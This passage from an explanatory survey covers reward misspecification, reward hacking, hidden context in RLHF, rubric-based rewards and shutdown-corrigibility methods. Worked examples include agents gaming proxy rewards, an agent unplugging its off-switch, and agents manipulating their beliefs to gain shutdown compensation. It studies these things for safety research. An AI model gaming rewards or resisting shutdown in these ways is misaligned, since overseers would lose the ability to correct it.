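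The second building shows why. Let p be the probability that the robot opens the door when the alarm is off, and q the probability that it opens the door when the alarm is on. Its return is 9p − 20q under the intended reward and 9p − q under the light penalty. The possible policies form a square, and the return under each reward rises fastest in one direction. If the two directions differ, then from any point inside the square, some step raises one return and lowers the other. For example, raising both p and q from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the intended return by −1.1 and the light-penalty return by +0.8.

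In larger environments, the coordinates are a policy's discounted frequencies, and every simple reward's return is a weighted sum of them. The possible points form a solid region, so one can move in any direction from a point inside it. Two rewards can therefore avoid conflict only if one is trivial or if both increase in exactly the same direction, in which case they rank all policies the same way.

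A small difference is enough to cause a conflict, although the conflict may be small too. If the designer sets the penalty to 19 instead of 20, raising p by 0.22 and q by 0.1 gains 0.08 under the designer's version and loses 0.02 under the intended one. The theorem covers only whether a conflict exists, not how large it is.

The conflict remains even if we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for policies that choose one action in each state with at least, say, 99% probability. The same argument applies because each of these sets still contains an open set of policies.

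The theorem can fail for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. In the door example, these are the four corners of the square. With a penalty of 20, the best policy is to open only when the alarm is off, followed by never opening, always opening, and opening only when the alarm is on. Any penalty above 9 gives the same ranking. At exactly 9, never opening the door and always opening it both earn 0, and below 9 they swap places. A penalty of 9 therefore loses one distinction but reverses none. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward always exists for a finite set of policies, provided that at least two of them have different discounted frequencies. In their proof, they gradually change the original reward into one that conflicts with it and find a point on the way where two policies tie.

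The protection disappears once the robot can randomise. With a penalty of 9, a robot that opens the door 50% of the time when the alarm is off and 40% of the time when it is on earns 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, which is more than it would earn by never opening it. The intended return of that policy is 4.5 − 8 = −3.5.

Even with deterministic policies, a reward that leaves something out can favour the wrong behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, when its owner values all three equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never conflicts with what the owner wants. But a reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this kind of setting, details can be safely omitted only if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward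 includes.

The result also applies to substitutes for context-dependent rewards. Once the augmented state includes the record that the original reward depends on, both rewards are simple. A non-trivial substitute that isn't order equivalent to the original must reverse the order of some pair of policies. For instance, the reward for playing a is a substitute for "repeat" but ranks "always b" below strict alternation.

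Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a conflict even if the agent is very unlikely to find the policies involved. It also treats both directions of conflict alike, although a policy that does badly under the proxy but very well for the designer does no harm, since training is unlikely to lead to it. They suggest ignoring small conflicts or weighting conflicts by how likely the agent is to encounter them. They also advise treating a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy itself before deploying it. Such testing would reveal the robot's mistake only if it included an alarm.

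### Mixing reward with long-run value

Some small errors in a reward do change the best policy for the worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give the agent credit for being in a promising position as well as for what it achieves. Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it straight back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting.

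With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the best average reward per step is 19/17 ≈ 1.12. In general, the best average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst is −1, which the agent gets by staying in the intermediate state forever.

The long-run value of a state is how much the agent can expect to gain by starting there and acting optimally. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues mix a fraction β of this value into the reward, giving (1 − β) × reward + β × value. In the table, β = 0.15 and values are measured relative to the common state.

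| State | True reward | Long-run value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Under the mixed reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1.7 per step, while the full cycle earns only (1.7 + 19.8)/17 ≈ 1.3. The optimal agent therefore stays, and its average true reward is −1. At β = 0.1 it would still complete the cycle, but it switches to staying at about β = 0.126.

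The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit. With ε = 0.001 and M = 1,000, mixing in about 0.2% of the value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent gets the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof assumes ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter conditions than necessary. For β = 0.1, the proof requires M > 900, but M = 20 is enough to trap the agent when ε = 0.033.

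In the 2026 AAAI version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues explain this with the same kind of geometry as the reward-hacking theorem. Each point gives the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. Because the agent can rarely reach the goal, the points form a very flat triangle, with the best policy at one corner and the policy of staying in the intermediate state at another. Tilting the reward slightly towards long-run value is enough to move the optimum from the first corner to the second.

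The designer could have used the same information safely by making long-run value the potential Φ for reward shaping. Shaping adds reward when the agent enters the intermediate state and subtracts reward when it goes back to the common state. Staying in a state adds Φ − Φ = 0, and a full cycle also adds 0, so the best policy doesn't change. The mixed reward is dangerous because it rewards the agent again at every step it stays in the intermediate state.

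Such a mixture can arise when people judge behaviour by where it leads. Suppose people compare two single moves from the same state and consider the long-run value of the resulting states, but the learning algorithm assumes they consider only immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the algorithm learns long-run value, up to a constant. In the three-state environment, this gives the worst possible average whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

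Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the agent can rarely revisit the states with high reward but can easily stay in unrewarding ones that lead to them. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

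The result also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. With ε = 0.001, M = 1,000 and β = 0.01, an agent that maximises its average reward stays in the intermediate state forever. Under the same mixed reward with γ = 0.9, staying has a return of about 90 and moving on to the goal has a return of about 909, so the agent moves on.

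## Whether a single reward can be learned from feedback given in different contexts

In the cases so far, the designer could write down both the intended reward and its replacement. Nobody can write down a reward for good conversation, so developers fit one to human judgements. Even if a suitable single reward exists, the fitting may not produce it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method shows people two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. A fitting procedure then looks for a number r for each response that best explains the answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that someone chooses A over B is

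P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two rewards are equal, people choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. The fitted function is called a reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

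A language model's state is the whole text so far, so any reward computed from the text is already simple. A reward for not repeating a joke, for example, needs no extra memory.

The text that a reward model scores doesn't show who is judging it, for what purpose or by which standard. A doctor and a patient may want different answers to the same medical question. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model. Their examples include differences between annotators, data collected under different instructions, and momentary errors of judgement. The reward model has to give each response one number, even if the response's value depends on the context.

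### Counting votes instead of averaging values

Suppose there are two possible responses, and their values depend on the context.

| Context | Share of judgements | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

An agent that can't tell the contexts apart should maximise the average value, just as the courier who can't phone the dispatcher should weight each goal by its probability. The right single reward therefore favours B by 3.4.

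Now suppose people always choose the response that is better in their own context. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. An agent that maximises this reward always gives A, for an average value of 0.6, while always giving B would average 4. If the agent knew the context, it could give the better response each time and average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6.

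More comparisons wouldn't correct the mistake. If B were worth 1 instead of 10 in the second context, people would give the same answers, but A would be better on average by 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from noiseless comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which helps most users slightly but harms low-income students a great deal.

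With more than two responses, the learned reward ranks them by Borda count, a score from voting theory that equals the average probability that a response beats another one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. This ranking can differ from both the average value and the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of contexts value A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, while the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. If the higher-valued response always wins a comparison, the learned reward ranks B first, with a Borda count of 0.7 to A's 0.6, even though A has the highest average value and is the majority's first choice.

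| Response | Average value | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but B gets the highest learned reward because it always beats C. If the developer removes C from the data, A comes first. The 60% who prefer A could also put A first by claiming that C is better than B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

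The learned reward and the average value produce the same ranking if the context acts like random noise, adding an independent amount to each response's value, drawn from the same distribution for every response. The theorem also requires that small differences between these amounts be possible, as they are with normally distributed noise. In the example with two responses, the amounts don't have the same distribution, because the context changes B's value by 10 and A's by only 1.

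The two rankings also agree on any pair of responses that every context ranks the same way, because the better response wins at least as often against every third response and always wins against the worse one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) states the Borda result for comparisons of whole runs, where the same argument applies.

### What noisy answers reveal

People usually answer less consistently when their preference is weak, so the noise in their answers contains some information about how strong the preference is. If people in each context follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then in the first example people in the first context choose A only 73% of the time, and people in the second almost never choose it. A wins 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 44% of comparisons, so the learned reward correctly favours B.

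This works only while preferences are weak enough to produce inconsistent answers. If A were better by 5 instead of 1 in the first context, it would win about 59.6% of all comparisons, even though B would still be better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives examples where the noise isn't enough. In one, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so they get the highest learned reward.

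The result can also depend on which responses the developer chooses to compare. In another of their examples, there are two equally common types of user. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5. It gets the highest learned reward if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first response does if the third makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they estimated rewards from a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying electric cars.

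In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average value a method can lose in the worst case. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a number β determines how consistently people choose the response they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, for every method there is some population where it achieves at most about 2/β of the best possible average. At β = 5, the exact bound is 39%.

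A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound when β is large. It searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. RLHF can do at least about twice as badly, and the gap can grow exponentially with β if the language model must also stay close to its original version, as developers usually require. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real populations are this unfavourable.

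Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct the learned policy if the developer knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. If every type of user answers every comparison, the developer can find the right policy in the limit. However, their method uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and they prove that no method of the same kind can correctly use the rest. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type instead.

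According to a result reviewed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a developer can't identify hidden types of annotator from choices between pairs of responses and needs rankings of at least three. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that some disagreement may arise because people had to choose between two responses when neither choice expressed their view, so it may not come from different types of people.

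### An experiment with two standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on data that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Annotators judged half the pairs of responses by which was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward model didn't receive the instructions, so they were hidden context.

The harmful responses in the test came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. For each jailbreak, the researchers checked whether the reward model gave a higher reward to a harmful response than to a safe one. For harmless prompts, they measured how often it gave the higher reward to the response that people judged more helpful.

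| Reward model | Data | Rewards the harmful response more | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, used cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of data did worse on each measure than the model trained for that measure alone. A system with two separate rewards could do better, but it would need a way to determine which one to apply to each prompt.

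The distributional model doesn't need this information. It gives each response a range of possible values instead of one number. Its cautious version scores each response by a value near the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. The ranges also show that some context is missing. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

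These rates describe reward models from 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train chatbots on the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how often a finished chatbot would have given a harmful answer.

### Stating the context first

Another approach is to give the context to the reward model. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues have the system first identify the context, then judge the responses in that context. Once the context is part of the input, the reward is simple again, as with any other augmented state.

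They show how errors in the two steps combine. Let p(z) be the probability of context z, and Δ(z) the amount by which A is better than B in that context. A hat marks the system's estimates. The error in the estimated average difference is at most

Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The left-hand sum is the error from misjudging the responses when the context is known, and the right-hand sum is the error from misjudging how likely each context is. In the 60/40 example, suppose the system estimates the probabilities as 70% and 30%, and the differences as 1 and −8 instead of 1 and −10. The sums are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9, for a total of 1.7. The actual error is also 1.7, because the system estimates an average difference of −1.7 instead of −3.4.

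More detailed contexts make responses easier to judge but are harder to infer. If the context were "the preferred response is B", judging would be trivial, but inferring that context would be as hard as judging the responses without it. Pitis and colleagues expect an intermediate level of detail to be useful when one context, such as a description of the user, settles many comparisons.

A dataset of more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo tests whether reward models use the context. In each example, the preference between two responses reverses with the context, which is either a short criterion or a description of the user's situation. For example, when a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one response is better for a nutrition class and the other for a business competition. A reward that depends only on the prompt and response can do no better than chance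 on such pairs.

| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The Mistral model after further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The further training used examples of the same kind, which partly explains the high scores in the last row. But it also raised the model's score from 67.9% to 78.7% on another group's test, where the context was a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot).

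Models sometimes ignored the context. A model instructed to rate bad responses higher should have disagreed with people's ordinary preferences almost every time. On real conversations, GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with those preferences 39% of the time, the specially trained model 52%, and another reward model 72%.

Context helped less when GPT-4 had to guess it from the prompt and responses alone. On the same source of real conversations, the trained model agreed with users 77.2% of the time without context and 78.1% with the guessed context. Agreement reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the user preferred, but that context could reveal the preferred response to the model.

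Inferring a user's profile from their earlier choices helped a trained model predict their other choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. The model predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Because these users were simulated, their preferences may have been more consistent than those of real people.

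Even when the context is available, the model has to find the relevant part. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), Ghate, Liu and colleagues tested six models on 165,888 comparisons, using user profiles based on the World Values Survey. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time without a profile and just under 75% with a full one, which included about 200 statements about the user's values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99%. This is partly a result of the design, because they kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with the relevant information. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be better at finding the relevant statements.

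Researchers have since tried other ways to supply the context. The reward model in *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a written principle as an extra input. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several reward functions using weights that depend on the prompt, so it can adapt only to differences the prompt reveals. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a few comparisons from a new person to infer how that person weighs a fixed set of features.

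*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that the usual tests of reward models mostly measure general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a model adapts to its user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more direct test, which reverses the preferences in a user's earlier choices without changing any of the text, then checks whether the model's prediction also reverses.

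### Written rubrics as rewards

Developers can also replace an overall judgement with a list of criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues give each criterion a weight. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a medical answer meets criteria with weights of 1 and 0.7 but misses one with a weight of 0.3, its reward is 1.7/2 = 0.85. In another version, the model considers all the criteria together and gives a single score.

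The rubric is part of the prompt, and the prompt is part of the text, so this is still one simple reward on the text. The rubric only makes clear which standard applies. It can't include the user's circumstances unless someone has supplied them.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading rubrics written by doctors.

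| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. But in a separate experiment on science questions, rubric training also improved accuracy on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% relative to training on one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, because it missed what particular prompts required.

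*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of checklists by using the same judge with and without them to train a model. The model initially met 78.1% of the requirements in a test of following instructions. Training with checklists raised this to 84.1%, while training on the judge's overall scores lowered it to 76.1%. Training with two fixed reward models raised it to 82.0% and 83.5%, but both lowered the average score on a second test, while checklists raised it. On a third test, of general conversation, one of the fixed reward models did much better than the checklists.

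Rubrics can leave things out too. In early checklist experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly and in a suitable style.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose rubric scores improved while its overall quality fell. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual errors and irrelevance. The judges applied the rubric correctly, so a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem.

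*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training. Developers can also use a different kind of reward where one is available. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that checking the final answer on closed problems and using rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone.

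### Judging part of a run

People often have to judge a short clip of behaviour, because a full run would take too long to watch. The context then includes what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider three things that people might be comparing:

- the partial return, which is the total reward within the clip
- the cumulative advantage, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one
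- the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value that the person expects after the clip ends

Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes before reaching some treasure, and two people both want it to lose as little as possible. One clip shows a single step left, to the edge of the grid, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2. If the first person thinks the edge is a dead end, they might expect the robot to lose 8 more after the first clip and 3 more after the second. The totals are then −9 and −5, so they would choose the second clip. If the second person thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear next to the treasure, they might expect it to lose only 1 more after the first clip, for a total of −2, and would choose the first clip.

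If a learning algorithm assumes that people compare only the partial return, it may wrongly count their expectations as rewards. This error led Marklund and colleagues' agent to stay in the intermediate state. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit a reward and an expected future value together. The table shows whether each assumption leads to a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how the environment works.

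| What people compare | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The guarantee for the bootstrapped return assumes that some simple reward describes the person's goals, and that the person judges a clip by the endless future they imagine after it. The imagined future must also eventually stop depending on where the clip ended. The person's beliefs about the environment don't have to be correct.

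Marklund and Van Roy tested whether a single reward can be learned from feedback given in different contexts. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from each person's choices between pairs of clips, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expected future values then cancelled.

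The algorithm learned from each person separately. If it had pooled their answers and fitted one set of expected values, their beliefs would have become hidden context again.

### Learning a reward that depends on history

Outside language models, the state may not include the history that people are judging. Suppose people compare complete runs and want the agent to alternate between a and b. A reward model that adds up one number for each action gives a, b, a, b and a, a, b, b the same total, because both contain two of each. The model also needs the previous action as input.

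*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) lets people grade a complete run on a scale with several levels. The grade can depend on the whole history, so the best policy may need memory.

In *RLAF* (2025), the comparisons come from an automaton instead of people. The automaton tracks how far each part of a run has progressed through a task, and the agent learns a reward from the resulting preferences. The method provably finds a nearly optimal policy if the preferences are consistent, the reward model can express the task and the agent explores enough. It often did better than reward machines in the paper's tests. But someone has to specify the automaton first, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could learn which past events matter from human judgements alone.

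## What equivalence implies for limiting the rewards an agent can be taught

One way to control what an agent learns is to restrict the rewards developers may use to teach it. A company might permit only simple rewards on a fixed state description, or only those on an approved list. The argument below about what such a list can achieve is derived from the earlier definitions and results and is not a published theorem.

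### What a permitted list excludes

Suppose a developer wants to use a conditional reward that isn't on the list of permitted rewards. If a permitted reward has exactly the same optimal policies, banning the conditional one doesn't change what a perfectly optimising agent can be taught. If the agent optimises imperfectly, the ban can change what it learns unless the two rewards also rank all other policies in the same order. Even then, the agent may learn faster under one reward than the other.

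Equivalent rewards can look different, so it is easy to ban one and miss another. Suppose a company bans the reward of 1 for opening a door and 0 for waiting, because it makes a robot open the door during an alarm. A reward of 0 for opening and −1 for waiting differs only by a constant and leads to the same behaviour. To ensure that no permitted reward makes "always open" optimal, the company would have to ban every reward that does so, including those that are the same for both actions.

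A rule that allows every simple reward and no others gives little protection. Every deterministic stationary policy is the only optimal policy for some simple reward, so developers can still teach any harmful behaviour that needs neither memory nor randomness.

If the list contains only a substitute for the conditional reward, the ban may rule out some of that reward's optimal policies. A developer who wants "repeat" can still teach an agent to always play a, but can't let it settle on either a or b without also letting it alternate. If the ban is meant to prevent harm, a single substitute makes it useless, because every policy that is optimal for the substitute is also optimal for the banned reward.

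The ban has an effect when no permitted reward can substitute for the banned one. Suppose a door robot's state shows only what is happening now. A security officer wants the robot to keep the door shut once an intruder alarm has sounded, even after the noise stops. A thief wants it to open the door to everyone once someone has said a code word. In both cases, the right action depends on whether something happened earlier, so every optimal policy needs memory and no simple reward on this state can replace the conditional one. The ban excludes both rewards because of what the robot would have to remember, regardless of whether the behaviour is harmful.

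If the state includes a bit for each event, both rewards become simple, so a rule that permits all simple rewards permits both. Each added bit also increases the number of behaviours that developers can teach. With four states and three actions, a simple reward can single out any of 81 deterministic policies. One extra bit doubles the number of states and raises the number of policies to 3⁸ = 6,561, and a second raises it to more than 43 million. For a language model, the rule would permit every reward that depends only on the text.

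A list of permitted rewards can be harmless in one environment and greatly reduce the intended return in another. In the building where the alarm never sounded, a company could have permitted only "open the door" without losing anything. In the second building, the same restriction would have lowered the robot's intended return from 9 to −11.

### Limits on how far ahead an agent looks

Some researchers propose restricting how far ahead an agent looks, as in MONA. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, discuss a "shutdown timer", which uses time-bounded goals to make the agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. They object that there may be no period long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe.

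Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that agents that care only about the next step often accept correction but perform worse. However, Hudson shows that an immediate reward can reproduce the behaviour of an agent that looks far ahead. The designer sets the reward for each action to the full return the agent could expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another leads to a reward of 10 on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the designer sets the immediate rewards to 1 for the first action and 9 for the second. An agent that cares only about its next reward then chooses the second, as an agent that looks far ahead would.

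So if a rule permits only immediate rewards, designers can still teach any optimal behaviour in a known environment, unless the rule also restricts how they calculate those rewards. MONA restricts this by using an overseer's judgement of each action instead of the agent's own estimate of where the action leads.

### Rewards that switch when an event occurs

Designers may also make a reward conditional for the sake of safety. They might want an agent to pursue one goal normally and a different one, such as shutting down, after someone asks. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, study rewards of the form

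I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₀,

where I is 1 if an event X occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent is paid according to R₁ in the first case and R₀ in the second.

If R₁ is easier to earn than R₀, the agent has an incentive to make X more likely. Suppose it can earn 10 if X occurs and 1 if it doesn't. When X has a probability of 0.1, the agent's expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases this to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, a gain of 7.2. If raising the probability reduces its reward by 2, the agent still has a net gain of 5.2, although the designer may have wanted it not to influence X.

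Two rewards can be equivalent on their own without being interchangeable as parts of a switched reward. For example, adding 9 to the payoff when X doesn't occur would make both payoffs 10, so the agent would no longer try to bring about X, even though each reward would still lead to the same behaviour on its own.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and each attendee looks like their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. Staff check people 1% of the time, and if the robot got the wristband wrong, they correct it and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

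The robot's expected reward per person is 149/300 ≈ 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. This rises to 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can then sell almost everyone a drink and staff rarely catch the mistakes. Each reward leads to sensible behaviour on its own, but their sum makes the robot give wristbands to children.

### Removing the agent's stake in the event

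If the agent can't affect the probability of X, as in an unriggable learning process, it can't gain by trying to change that probability. For cases where the agent can affect X, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer several "indifference" methods for changing the reward. They designed these to work even when nobody fully understands the original reward.

The *policy counterfactual* applies the counterfactual method from reward learning to X. For the robot, the default policy is to check everyone's identification, so the drinks reward depends on whether the person would have received a wristband after a check, that is, whether they are an adult. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. However, the reward no longer depends on real decisions about X. If staff took a wristband away from a drunk adult, the robot would still earn reward for serving that person.

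The *causal counterfactual* keeps that control. It replaces X and its absence with two real events that the agent can't influence. Whatever the agent does, each event must be no more likely than the outcome it stands for. So once X is certain, the stand-in for its absence has probability 0, and the agent maximises R₁. Likewise, the agent maximises R₀ once the absence of X is certain.

In the concert example, drinks count only for the 1% of people whose identification the staff happened to check. A drink earns 1 if the person had valid identification and −1 if not. The robot usually doesn't know who was checked, so it has to treat everyone as if they might have been. The method fails if the agent can learn that neither stand-in event happened, because nothing it does then affects this part of its reward. The method also makes the reward much weaker. After the robot gives a wristband to someone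 who looks like an adult and hears of no correction, serving them is worth only 2/299 ≈ 0.007 on average, instead of 1.

*Effective disbelief* makes an agent act as if some event that it can't influence will never happen. The designer gives the agent a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so only the other cases affect its choices. If the event is "staff don't check this person", the robot behaves as if they check everyone, and stops giving wristbands to people who look too young. The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for the event. If its reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads, it will accept a bet that loses 1,000 on heads and wins 1 on tails.

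The last method, *seamless transition*, is for an agent that should pursue R until a certain time and R′ afterwards. At the switch, the agent receives a correction equal to the best return it could have expected from continuing with R, minus the return it now expects from R′. If these are 10 and 1, the correction is 9 and the total is 10. If the agent had prepared for the switch and could expect 5 from R′, the correction would be 5 and the total would still be 10. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing for R′ or preventing the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

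This indifference has drawbacks when the switch is a shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent that acts as if shutdown were impossible has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Hudson adds that the agent could gain by changing its own beliefs. If it convinced itself just before shutdown that continuing was worth 100, it would receive 100 as compensation. The method also doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown.

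### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an ordinary goal into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates. Updates are goal changes or shutdowns that people request through approved channels. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's optimal actions would stay the same even if update requests in any set of states were guaranteed to leave its goal unchanged.

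The construction begins with the immediate payments described earlier, which equal the long-term value of each action. These alone don't help, because an action that prevents shutdown has a high long-term value and so gets a high payment. Hudson therefore makes three further changes:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject updates, and rejecting them is free.
2. The payment for an action is the return the agent could expect under the original goal if it rejected updates, whether or not it actually does.
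3. The agent gets a small bonus for choosing to accept updates.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a task, but there is an even chance that someone will ask it to stop, in which case it gets nothing. Unplugging the off-switch reduces its reward by 2. The bonus in the table is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
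| Do the task and accept updates | 5 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 8 | 9 |

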